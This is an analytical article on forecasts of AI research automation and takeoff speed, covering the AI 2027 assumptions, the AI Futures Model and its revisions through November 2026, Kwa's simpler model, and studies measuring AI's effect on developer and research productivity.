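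| Middle estimates | 4.8 months | 3.6 months | 1.9 months | 0.9 years |
| Superhuman coder's multiplier is 2 instead of 5 | 8.7 months | 3.6 months | 1.9 months | 1.2 years |
| Every multiplier is half as large | 9.5 months | 7.1 months | 3.8 months | 1.7 years |
| Multiplier stops rising at 25 | 4.8 months | 9.1 months | 46 months | 5.0 years |
| Multiplier stays at 5 | 9.6 months | 46 months | 228 months | 23.6 years |

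Halving every multiplier would double the time to superintelligence, which would still arrive in under two years. But if the multiplier stayed at 5, it would take more than 23 years. A one-year takeoff therefore depends less on how much automated coding helps than on whether AI keeps improving at the rest of research afterwards.

Kokotajlo and Lifland's 80% interval runs from two weeks to 56 years for the second step, from about four days to more than a century for the third, and from June 2027 to after 2100 for the arrival of superintelligence. Even these intervals are too narrow, because the simulation treats the multipliers as known. The simulation also leaves out growth in the company's supply of chips, which would shorten the takeoff.

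Forecasters from FutureSearch expected the second step to take a year, more than three times as long as in the calculation above, although they thought people would need only 11.5 years for it instead of 19. So they must have expected AI to speed up research only about 11-fold on average over the step, compared with about 64-fold in that calculation.

### Where the human-only times come from

The four-year estimate for the first step combines several guesses about what a superhuman coder would lack. Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that the step would take about two years if the company only had to build new training environments, such as ones where an AI manages a research team. They guessed about five years if the training also needed much more compute, or if AI first needed a scientific advance such as learning from far less data. They thought such obstacles take years, not decades, because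 AI research had overcome many similar ones in the previous ten years.

The 19 years come from the rule that each doubling of cumulative research effort multiplies AI's research ability by a fixed amount. Kokotajlo and Lifland supposed that the company would have put in 10 years' worth of research by the time AI matched its median researcher, and would need another 5 to match its best, increasing the total by a factor of 1.5. The next milestone, the superintelligent AI researcher, is two more jumps in ability as large as the one from median to best. The total must therefore grow by a factor of 1.5 twice more, from 15 to 33.75 years, an increase of almost 19.

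This rule makes the result very sensitive to the 5-year estimate for matching the best researcher. If that took 10 years, the next step would take 60 years instead of 19. The forecasters' range for that estimate was 1 to 25 years, which means the next step could take from 2.3 to almost 400 years. They used the same rule for the last step, where the interval runs from 2.4 to a million years.

Lifland told AXRP that the human-only times were probably the method's biggest weakness, because it is hard to know how to ask anyone about them. A researcher can estimate how much losing chips would slow her work, but she has much less basis for estimating how many years her colleagues would need to invent AI far better than themselves.

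### From hundredfold coding to a fivefold speed-up

Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that a superhuman coder would make the coding part of research about 100 times faster. But researchers would still have to wait for experiments to run, discuss the results and decide what to try next.

Amdahl's law shows how much these other steps limit the overall speed-up if nothing else changes. If coding takes half of the research cycle and becomes 100 times faster, the whole cycle becomes only about twice as fast. For the same speed-up in coding to make the cycle five times faster, coding would have to take 81% of the cycle.

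The forecasters reached five differently, by expecting the company to use its nearly unlimited coding labour to get more out of its chips.

| What changes | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| The company moves compute between projects as each becomes ready | 1.5 to 3 times |
| Researchers design smaller experiments | 1.2 to 2 times |
| AI finds bugs beforehand and stops failing experiments early | 1.2 to 2 times |
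| Experiments test more things at once | 1.1 to 1.5 times |
| Copies of one AI share the same blind spots | 0.8 to 1 times |

The largest gain would come from giving the best team all of a company's chips. A company normally spreads its chips over many projects, because a team that got all of them would leave them idle while it wrote code. Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that raising the best team's share from 20% to 100% would make it only about 1.5 times as fast today. If coding took almost no time, the team could start each experiment as soon as the last one finished and go about five times as fast.

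The forecasters combined these ranges in Guesstimate, a tool for calculating with uncertain numbers, and got a speed-up of 5.8, with a 90% interval from 3.4 to 10. They settled on 5, which they called a guess, and there are good reasons to think it is too high. The same method gave a multiplier of 417 for the superhuman AI researcher, which they rejected because it felt too high. They also knew of a survey in which five current and former employees of leading AI companies estimated a similar speed-up both directly and factor by factor. The direct estimates averaged about 5, but the factors multiplied to about 14. If estimating factor by factor inflated the superhuman coder's multiplier by the same proportion, the corrected multiplier would be about 2. As the earlier table shows, this change alone would lengthen the takeoff by only four months.

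*When Decades Become Days*, a Second Thoughts blog post on the assumptions behind AI 2027, similarly objects that engineers do many things besides writing code, so automating 80% of their work would require much broader abilities than AI had in 2025. Even automating 80% wouldn't give a fivefold speed-up, because progress also depends on chips and data. For a fivefold speed-up, AI would have to automate much more than 80% of AI research or help researchers choose better experiments.

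Kokotajlo and Lifland's general reply to such arguments was that research can still go more than twice as fast if AI chooses much better experiments, even if carrying out experiments takes half of researchers' time and AI can't speed that up at all. This is correct, but it supports the later multipliers more than the estimate of 5, because the forecasters left out any help with choosing experiments when they made that estimate.

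### Waiting for experiments

The multiplier of 25 for the superhuman AI researcher includes an explicit allowance for compute. Kokotajlo and Lifland began by imagining that everyone at the company worked 30 times faster with the same chips, so that each hour of work came with a thirtieth of the usual compute. In a Slack poll, six AI safety researchers had been asked how fast they would progress with a tenth of their compute, and the median answer was 60% of their current speed. The forecasters lowered this to 40%, because research at the leading companies needs more compute, and extended it to a thirtieth. They concluded that the company would go about 7 times faster. (Their formula actually gives nearly 8.)

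Much of the disagreement about compute is over that 40% figure. The same formula would give a 14-fold speed-up with the original 60%, and less than threefold with 20%. If a company with a tenth of its compute made only a tenth as much progress, working faster wouldn't help at all. The available evidence for the figure is six people's answers and the forecasters' adjustment.

They then multiplied by 3 for having 30 times as many workers, by 2.5 for making every worker as good as the best, and by roughly a half for the lack of diversity among copies. The result was 26. Another estimate started from the direct answers of the five employees, who had imagined 30 copies of everyone at their company, each working 30 times as fast. The employees expected this to make overall progress about five times faster. The forecasters doubled that figure because only about half of AI progress comes from software,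 then multiplied by the same 2.5 and got 24. They were surprised that the two results were so close, but both methods use the 2.5, which comes from the forecasters' own survey of eight friends at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

The multiplier of 250 is based on the same survey. The friends' median answer was that research would go 3.25 times faster if everyone had the research taste of the company's best people instead of its median person. Kokotajlo and Lifland defined the superintelligent AI researcher as two such jumps above the best person, which multiplies research speed by about 10 (3.25 squared).

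The forecasters had reason to expect better research taste to compensate for the shortage of chips. Lifland said on AXRP that an AI that can write any code instantly still has the same number of chips, but an AI with five times better taste gets five times as much out of each experiment. Leading companies also pay their best researchers enormous salaries, which suggests that judgement is worth a lot even when compute is scarce. Neither point shows how far taste can rise above the human level. Second Thoughts notes that some practitioners compare their work to alchemy, because they can't tell in advance which ideas will succeed. If much of this unpredictability comes from the subject rather than from the researchers, taste will reach its limit sooner than the forecasters assumed.

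Some experiments also have to be run in the outside world. Second Thoughts gives the example of Waymo, which rented a San Francisco car park for its idle driverless cars and found that they honked at one another at night, a problem nobody had found in testing. An AI company can test a new training method in its own data centre, but superintelligence also includes being better than the best human at running a business. In the fast scenario, AI would have to learn this in a few months without running many businesses.

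### When each improvement is harder to find

Every software improvement makes the next AI better at research, but it also uses up an idea that was relatively easy to find. Forecasters describe the balance between these effects with a number called r, which is how many times AI's research ability doubles when total research effort doubles. If AI does all the research, each doubling of its ability takes less time than the one before when r is above 1, and more time when r is below 1.

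In the simplest version of this model, each doubling takes 2<sup>(1/r − 1)</sup> times as long as the previous one. Ten doublings make AI about a thousand times better at research. The table gives the total time they take as a multiple of the time for the first doubling.

| r | Who has proposed it | Time for each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Kokotajlo and Lifland | 59% | 2.5 |
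| 2 | Davidson in 2022 | 71% | 3.3 |
| 1.2 | Davidson by 2025 | 89% | 6.3 |
| 1 | The dividing line | 100% | 10 |
| 0.8 | An example below the line | 119% | 25 |

Tom Davidson wrote a 2023 report on takeoff speeds that many later models follow. According to Kokotajlo and Lifland, he gave a 65% chance that AI software would at some point improve itself at an accelerating rate on a fixed stock of chips. In later work he gave a 50% chance that, once AI had automated all AI research, three years of normal progress would happen in one year. That speed-up would still be frightening, but it is much milder than the one in AI 2027. Davidson also published a follow-up with Daniel Eth that made much the same argument.

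Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, writing for the research organization Epoch AI, thought that r was probably near or below 1 after allowing for the compute and data that experiments need. If it began above 1, they expected it to fall below 1 soon, and software efficiency to grow less than tenfold before the acceleration ended. They also doubted that AI research would be among the first jobs to be automated, because it requires a wide range of abilities. Kokotajlo and Lifland answered that companies have the strongest incentive to automate AI research and plenty of data to do it with, and that coding had already proved unusually easy to automate.

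The disagreement about r is partly about how to measure improvements in algorithms. Davidson mainly measured how much less compute modern algorithms need to match an old AI system. Kokotajlo and Lifland would rather measure how much more compute the old algorithms would need to match a modern system, which might be an impossible amount. Similarly, Magnus Carlsen, the chess champion, wouldn't reach the level of the best chess programs even if he studied for billions of years. Davidson doubles his estimate of r to allow for this, but Kokotajlo and Lifland think he should raise it further.

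They may be right, but they calculated their r of 4 from guesses rather than measuring it independently. They guessed that humans working without AI help would need 10 years of research to build AI that matches the median researcher, and 5 more to match the best. If the last part of that research took 10 years instead of 5, r would be about 2.3, the second and third steps of the takeoff would take about 11 months each, and the whole takeoff would last more than two years.

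### Experiments and records from software companies

Software developers already use AI every day, so researchers can measure some of its effects on coding. The first randomized trial on experienced developers' own projects found that AI slowed them down. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly assigned each task, with equal odds, to allow or forbid AI. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

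This result comes from developers using early-2025 AI, mostly Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, on large projects they knew very well. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code. The trial remains important because it also found that people can be badly wrong about whether AI is saving them time.

Starting in August 2025, METR (2026) repeated the experiment with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Tasks with AI took 18% less time (a 1.2x speedup) among the 10 developers who returned from the first trial, and 4% less among the 47 new ones. Both confidence intervals include zero.

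METR considers even these figures unreliable, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of developers said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One developer completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off more people. The true speed-up is therefore probably larger, but nobody knows by how much. Lifland told AXRP that he had hoped to base a future version of his model on such measurements.

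Company records cover more people but lack random assignment. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year. Output was measured in merged pull requests, sets of code changes that a developer submits and the company accepts.

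The company nearly doubled them in the tenth month. To separate AI's effect from the order's, He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after they began using AI with the change among developers whose use stayed the same. Output rose by about 12% at first and kept rising with experience. With strict controls for company-wide changes at the time, it reached 1.5 times the earlier level. Longer hours explained at most a fifth of the gain. The requests also became larger, so developers weren't just splitting up their work.

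The gain was concentrated in newer code and barely present in old code. Review requests per reviewer doubled, and reviewers increasingly approved them without comment. The size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it. The researchers regard their result as closer to an upper limit than to an average, because the company was enthusiastic about AI and didn't limit how much developers could use.

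The effect shrinks further between writing code and releasing a product. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. Autocomplete raised the number of code changes by 40%, and the increase reached 140% with the addition of interactive agents and 180% with the further addition of autonomous agents. According to MIT Sloan, the number of projects rose by only 50% and releases by 30%. More new apps appeared in app stores, but total app use didn't grow.

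Demirer and colleagues attribute this to the human work that remains. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort is 0.25, so more of one is a poor replacement for the other. In economists' standard formula for this, if AI and human effort start with equal weight, even unlimited AI effort raises output by only 26%. Unlimited AI effort could raise output fivefold only if human effort had a weight of less than 1%.

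AI research differs from selling apps, and a company that improves its own algorithms doesn't need customers to download them. The estimate also describes how people worked with the tools of the time, before companies had reorganized around them. But it is the best measurement of how much faster the whole process goes when one part takes almost no effort, which Kokotajlo and Lifland had to guess. It suggests a multiplier far below 5 as long as people do the rest of the work.

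### What companies and workers report about themselves

Self-reported gains are usually larger. METR (2026) surveyed 349 engineers, researchers and other technical workers between February and April 2026 about AI's effect on their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but only producing work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the wording of the question. AI makes some tasks, such as building an elaborate data dashboard, so quick that people do them even when they matter little.

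METR doubts even the lower figures. Its own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. METR was able to check the public work of two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated. In the earlier trial, developers overestimated the time they saved by about 40 percentage points. If the people reporting a threefold speed-up were off by the same amount, their tasks would take 73% of the original time, a 1.4-fold speed-up.

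The same problem affects what AI companies say about their own staff. METR notes that Anthropic's surveys for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 had fewer than 20 respondents each, and the one for Claude Mythos was a 130-person Slack poll. METR suspects that respondents were thinking about how long their current tasks would take by hand, including tasks they would never have started without AI.

Other companies report how much of their code AI writes. According to the review *Vibe Coding* (2026), Google said that AI wrote 75% of its new code in 2026, up from a little over a quarter in late 2024, and the payments company Stripe said that its agents produce more than 1,300 merged pull requests a week with no human-written code. These figures are a poor measure of speed, and a 75% share does not imply a fourfold speed-up. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI wrote about 90% of pull requests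 by the end of the study, by the company's own labels, while output had doubled. *Vibe Coding* also describes a panel of 22,000 developers who had lasting individual gains, but review times and bugs grew several times faster than those gains.

### Can AI agents do the research as well?

None of these studies measures research taste, on which most of the takeoff forecast depends. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested something close to it. For each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, they gave the paper's central question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model use and additional credits for chips. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would.

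This design avoids two problems with earlier tests. Most give an agent a score to improve. Agents have beaten human experts at several such tasks, but choosing what to investigate doesn't come with a score. Other groups have submitted AI-written papers to ordinary peer review, which is unreliable. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A company can also submit many papers and mention only the one that was accepted.

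The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' test did all the engineering without human help. Their papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, and both authors clearly rejected them. The agents started with ideas much like the authors' own, but tested them on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human authors later found, and the agents responded by adding caveats. They left more than half of their model-use budget unspent.

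Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in its own agent software and found nearly all the same failures, so the result doesn't depend on one model. They plan to test newer models, including Opus 5, on more papers.

The contrast between the engineering and the research fits the order of milestones in AI 2027, in which AI masters coding well before it masters research. It also counts somewhat against the 15% chance that the step between them would take no time, although neither model was a superhuman coder. A company could probably train an agent to use its whole budget. Teaching it to recognize when a question is worth a better experiment is harder, because nobody has an automatic test for that. Kokotajlo and Lifland expected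 the step to take people about five years in such a case. Their interval for the step went up to 10 years. Even 10 years of human research would take AI only about 12 months if the multiplier started at 5, or about 22 months if it started at 2.

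## How the forecast dates have moved and how they compare

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced the separate timelines and takeoff models behind AI 2027 with a single simulation, the AI Futures Model. Its median date for the full automation of coding was three to five years later than the old model's. During 2026 Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their own dates earlier three times, and by November both expected AI to take over AI research in 2027.

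### The three stages of the AI Futures Model

The first stage ends when a company has an automated coder. AI Futures Project starts from METR's time-horizon trend, guesses what horizon an automated coder would need, and works out how much effective compute the company must reach. How quickly the company gets there depends on its chips, its human researchers and the help they get from AI. Limits on chip production, investment, energy or hiring would slow it down. Superexponential growth in time horizons, which Lifland's median settings include, would speed it up.

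The second stage runs from the automated coder to the superhuman AI researcher, which makes human researchers unnecessary. At the start of this stage, AI does all the coding but mainly lacks research taste. The stage is short if the AI's taste is already close to human level by then, or if it improves quickly with more effective compute. The stage is long if research is limited mainly by the supply of chips, because then automated coding speeds up the search for better AI only a little.

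In the third stage, AI does all the research. How fast this stage goes depends largely on whether AI's taste improves quickly enough to make up for ideas getting harder to find. If better taste alone, without more chips or better coding, makes each doubling of the progress multiplier faster than the last, the group calls this a "taste-only singularity". The group estimates that each doubling in the AI 2027 takeoff model took about 70% as long as the one before. In the new model's median case, with taste alone, each doubling takes 20% longer than the one before. Ten doublings would therefore take 26 times as long as the first, compared with 3.2 times in the old model.

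Most of that change comes from a lower estimate of how fast AI's taste improves, which the group now bases on how quickly AI has passed through the human range at other skills. The uncertainty is still very large. Doublings get faster in 38% of the simulated runs, and in 17% they speed up at least as sharply as in AI 2027. The new model also lets the company's supply of chips grow, so AI can reach superintelligence even if the feedback from taste fades. With Lifland's settings, the model gave a 26% chance of going from an automated coder to superintelligence within a year and 43% within three years. He raised these to 30% and 60%, partly because the model leaves out AI that designs and builds chips.

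### Why the December dates were later

With every input at its median, the old time-horizon simulation predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027 if growth was superexponential and in September 2028 if it was exponential. The AI Futures Model predicts one in December 2031. The group broke down the five-year gap between January 2027 and December 2031 as follows.

| Change | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
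| AI speeds up research less before the superhuman coder arrives | 2 years |
| The company's chips and staff grow more slowly | 1 year |
| Experiments need chips as well as labour | 1 year |
| New estimates, mostly of how time horizons grow | 1 year |

The two-year item includes the interpolation bug and the old model's failure to allow for diminishing returns. Very little of the total delay came from observing AI progress. The group attributes 0.6 years to 80% time horizons growing more slowly than it expected, and even that figure leaves out Claude Opus 4.5's good result on the 50% time horizon.

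Lifland's overall forecast moved less than his model's. In April 2025 his model's median for a superhuman coder was December 2028, but his overall median was 2030 because he expected the model to contain mistakes he hadn't found. In December 2025 the new model's median for an automated coder was late 2030, and his overall median was mid-2032, again later to account for undiscovered mistakes, and also for a possible shortage of training data. His 80% interval ran from mid-2027 to 2085.

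Kokotajlo felt an automated coder couldn't be more than five years away, but he mostly deferred to the model and kept its median, late 2029. Changing his settings to plain exponential growth moved the date to 2034. Combining exponential growth with the shorter doubling time seen since 2024, about four months, moved the date to 2030.

### METR's simpler model

This sensitivity to time horizons bothered Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR. The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, and Kwa found that changing just one of them, which sets how much easier or harder each doubling of the horizon gets, could move the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, published in February 2026, he built a version with eight parameters and no time horizons. It has two equations:

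S′ = (L / (1 − f))<sup>α</sup> × C<sup>ζ</sup> × S<sup>1 − β</sup>

f = 1 / (1 + (E / (C × S))<sup>v</sup>)

S is the efficiency of the company's software, and S′ is how fast it rises. L is human labour, C is compute, and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. E is the effective compute at which AI can do half of them. The exponents α and ζ set how much adding labour and compute helps, β sets how quickly improvements get harder to find, and v sets how quickly automation increases as AI improves.

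People work only on the tasks AI can't do, so if AI does half the tasks, each remaining task gets twice as much human labour, and if it does 99%, each gets 100 times as much. But Kwa's ranges imply that α is between roughly 0.1 and 0.35, so multiplying labour by 100 speeds up research only 1.6 to 5 times.

The second equation is the same S-shaped curve that METR fits to time horizons. Kwa assumed that AI could do between 25% and 50% of research tasks in January 2026. Going from 50% to 99% takes about a thousandfold increase in effective compute at the fast end of his range for v, and about a 240-million-fold increase at the slow end. He put software gains at 5-fold a year and growth in compute at 2.6-fold, so effective compute grows 13-fold a year. If those rates continued, the increase would take 2.7 years at the fast end and 7.5 years at the slow end. In his simulation, where the growth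 rates change, the median date for 99% automation is 2032.

Kwa assumed that capabilities don't grow superexponentially, that AI never automates the last fraction of research, and that plenty of work on one task can't make up for too little on another. He expected these three assumptions to make the date too late. He also let compute substitute for labour more easily than the AI Futures Model does, which pushes the date earlier. His model doesn't treat research taste as a separate skill or include effects of AI on the wider economy that would feed back into AI research, so it can't show how quickly superintelligence would follow.

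Kwa spent about 15 hours on the work and put little weight on the exact year. His broader conclusion was that any reasonable model would predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress stalled or people deliberately slowed it. In his own model, a later date requires both slow automation and steeply diminishing returns. The agreement with the AI Futures Model is weaker support than it looks, because Kwa adapted his model from that one and took many of his inputs from similar educated guesses. He also didn't think he could test his model on past data, since AI had automated very little research before 2025.

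### The revisions of April and August 2026

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the group's first revision after December, brought the dates forward by about a year and a half. Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030, though the December post had put Lifland's at mid-2032. The group attributed the changes to METR's new suite of tasks, results for new models including Claude Opus 4.6, a shorter doubling time, and a lower requirement from Kokotajlo. Kokotajlo cut his doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his from 5.5 to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% horizon he required of an automated coder from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

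A rough calculation suggests that the change in doubling time mattered more than the change in the required horizon. The calculation assumes that the best 80% horizon is one hour, a working year has 2,000 hours and growth is exponential. Reaching a three-year horizon then takes 69 months at the old doubling time and 50 at Kokotajlo's new one. Lowering the requirement to one year shortens this by only another six months. METR's new suite had made growth look faster, so some of this revision reflects the change of suite.

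By August the group no longer wanted to depend so heavily on METR's chart. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, conceded that nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They added two other ways of estimating the date. The one they prefer uses coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes a company's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so they assume that the amount above 1 grows exponentially. The waiting time is then

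D × log<sub>2</sub>((U − 1) / (u − 1)) months,

where u is today's uplift, U is the uplift that an automated coder would provide, and D is the number of months that the amount above 1 takes to double. Kokotajlo's medians were 2, 20 and 5 months. The amount above 1 must therefore grow 19-fold, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The table shows what happens when one of his inputs changes.

| Input changed | Automated coder arrives |
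|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Today's uplift is 4, as Anthropic's staff reported in April | September 2027 |
| Today's uplift is 1.04, about the lowest Kokotajlo considered | April 2030 |
| Doubling takes 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| An automated coder needs an uplift of 32 | September 2028 |

All these dates fall within about two and a half years, a much narrower range than 2028 to 2049. But the group took the doubling time largely from surveys of Anthropic's employees, whose reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The growth rate may still be roughly right if employees always exaggerate by the same proportion, but the forecast date will be too early if they exaggerate more as enthusiasm for AI grows.

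The other new method relates the leading AI company's annual revenue to its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. So far, revenue has risen tenfold for every 15 points on the index. The forecasters then guess how much a company would be earning when it first had an automated coder. Revenue is easy to measure, but it also depends on prices and on how much of its compute a company uses to serve customers.

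All three methods gave Kokotajlo about the same date, which made him more confident. But the methods were less independent than this agreement suggests, because he chose the inputs to all of them. The group acknowledged that its members might have been subconsciously biased towards inputs that confirmed their existing views. Lifland had also seen results from the simple uplift model before choosing his settings. The new methods moved the group's dates only slightly earlier. The group said its dates assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, without a government or company deliberately slowing it.

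| Forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | Not given | 2030 |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Mid-2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 | About 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The last two rows describe a harder milestone than the automated-coder rows above them, so comparing the two groups understates how much earlier the dates have become.

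### The report from inside Anthropic

That revision came five days after METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's researchers had spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, including results from unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports the main result, that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, on the company's own version of the Epoch index (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to help from AI.

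In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast. This is a much stronger claim than saying that Anthropic's staff were 1.7 times as productive, because progress also depends on chips. Even with the highest α in Kwa's range, labour would have to count for about 4.5 times as much to speed up research 1.7 times, which would mean AI was already doing 78% of research tasks. In August, even Kokotajlo's settings had given less than a 4% chance of such a large speed-up by November.

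The group had tried several methods and now thought that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. Its members gave between a 35% and 65% chance that AI would be at least as good as top human experts at virtually every cognitive task before 2028.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the productivity gains that employees report | Mid-2028 |
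| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in AI's speed-up of research per point on the Epoch index | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the AI Futures Model's runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

The last method is the weakest. If the model gave an event less than a 4% chance, keeping only the runs in which it happened leaves few runs, and unusual ones. In the typical surviving run, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher in September 2026. That fits badly with the poor research judgement that agents showed in Kirgis and colleagues' test, although those agents ran on older, public models. The failed prediction could also mean the model is wrong, and filtering its runs wouldn't correct the error. Lifland and colleagues looked into this possibility but reached no firm conclusion.

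The other methods depend heavily on Anthropic's own data, and METR's headline figure is sensitive to how it is calculated. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that the acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. If AI caused 80% of the smaller gain, it was speeding up progress about 1.3 times. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also warned that the index measures tasks that are easy to check, and that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later growth look fast.

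In informal polls, Anthropic's staff reported that the newest model made them about 12 times as productive. If that figure were an accurate measure of coding uplift, the company would be less than one doubling away from Kokotajlo's threshold for an automated coder. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence.

Outsiders can't check the rest, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that METR also depends on Anthropic's cooperation for its access. Cotra, who works at METR and shares much of the alarm, said the debate most urgently needed more and better concrete evidence. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* discusses data on OpenAI's research tasks that seem to point the other way, since 80% horizons on real work there grew far more slowly than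 the forecasts implied. Models could be improving faster on tidy benchmarks but still slowly on messy work. If so, the November dates are probably too early, because a superhuman AI researcher would have to do the messy work.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed with the direction of the revision but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He worried that people were starting to treat superintelligence in 2027 as the default. He also thought the revision should have come months earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI were already saying much the same about their own progress.

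### Other forecasters and other milestones

Published forecasts of "AGI" differ by almost a century, but much of this comes from asking about different things. In a 2023 survey of AI academics by AI Impacts, a research group, for example, the median date for unaided machines to outperform humans at every possible task was 2047, while the median date for all human occupations to become fully automatable was 2116. A machine that is better at every task should be able to do every job, so the 69-year gap is probably due to the wording. The answers also changed a lot depending on whether the survey asked for the probability by a given year or the year for a given probability.

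Scott Alexander, a co-author of AI 2027, forecasts a different milestone. In *My AI Opinions*, published on Astral Codex Ten in June 2026, he gives a 25% chance that AI will be intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2027, a 50% chance by 2034 and a 75% chance by 2045. These dates are for what AI could do, and he gives only a 50% chance that it will actually be doing even half of those jobs within ten years of reaching that point.

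| Forecast | What has to happen | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | A company would rather lose its software engineers than its coding AI | Mid-2028 |
| Lifland, April 2026 | The same | Mid-2030 |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland, November 2026 | AI does all AI research, if nobody deliberately slows it | 2027 |
| Kwa, February 2026 | AI does 99% of AI research, if compute and algorithms follow current trends | 2032 |
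| Metaculus and Manifold combined, cited in December 2025 | AGI, on the forecasting sites' own definitions | 2030 |
| Alexander, June 2026 | AI could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 2034 |
| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | Machines outperform humans at every task | 2047 |
| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | Machines could do every occupation | 2116 |

Forecasts of similar milestones are much closer together. In August Lifland expected a superhuman AI researcher in about 2030, two years before Kwa's date for 99% automation. But these forecasters read one another's work and share many assumptions, so their forecasts shouldn't be counted as independent. The academics disagree with them, and the survey's wording and three years of progress since then don't fully explain the academics' later dates.

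Recent results give some reason to trust the academics' dates less. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting geopolitical events, underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but were still too slow, and company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. Progress the leaders expected in six months typically took six to 18 months. This is useful evidence about the next year or two, but it can't settle whether AI will replace researchers, because nobody can score that prediction yet.

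### Whether moving dates discredit the method

The press treated the December 2025 revision as a postponement. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported that the group had delayed its "doom timeline", and quoted Kokotajlo's new date of "around 2030". Readers are right to be suspicious of postponements, because a forecaster who puts off the date whenever it gets close can never be proved wrong. But all three later revisions brought the dates closer. The group introduced the April one by reminding readers that it had promised to move its dates in both directions.

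A forecast that never moves generally doesn't reflect new information. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, has said since 2001 that AGI has a 50% chance of arriving by 2028. If he turns out to be right, his steadiness will be impressive, but it won't show that he had a better method than people whose dates moved. Dates from older models have changed too. Davidson's takeoff model originally gave 2040 for AGI, and with newer data on compute and algorithms it gives the late 2020s or early 2030s.

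How far a forecast may reasonably move depends on how uncertain it was. The April shift of a year and a half is small compared with an interval that ran to 2085. The November shift is harder to justify. In December 2025 Lifland gave a 10% chance of an automated coder by mid-2027, so he can't have given much more to a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027. Eleven months later he thought a superhuman AI researcher by then was more likely than not. If a forecaster is well calibrated, a probability that starts at 10% should climb to 50% at most one time in five, because otherwise the event would happen more than 10% of the time. A single move of this size is therefore unusual, but it doesn't show that the forecasts are poorly calibrated. Several such moves in different directions would suggest that the forecasts swing too much.

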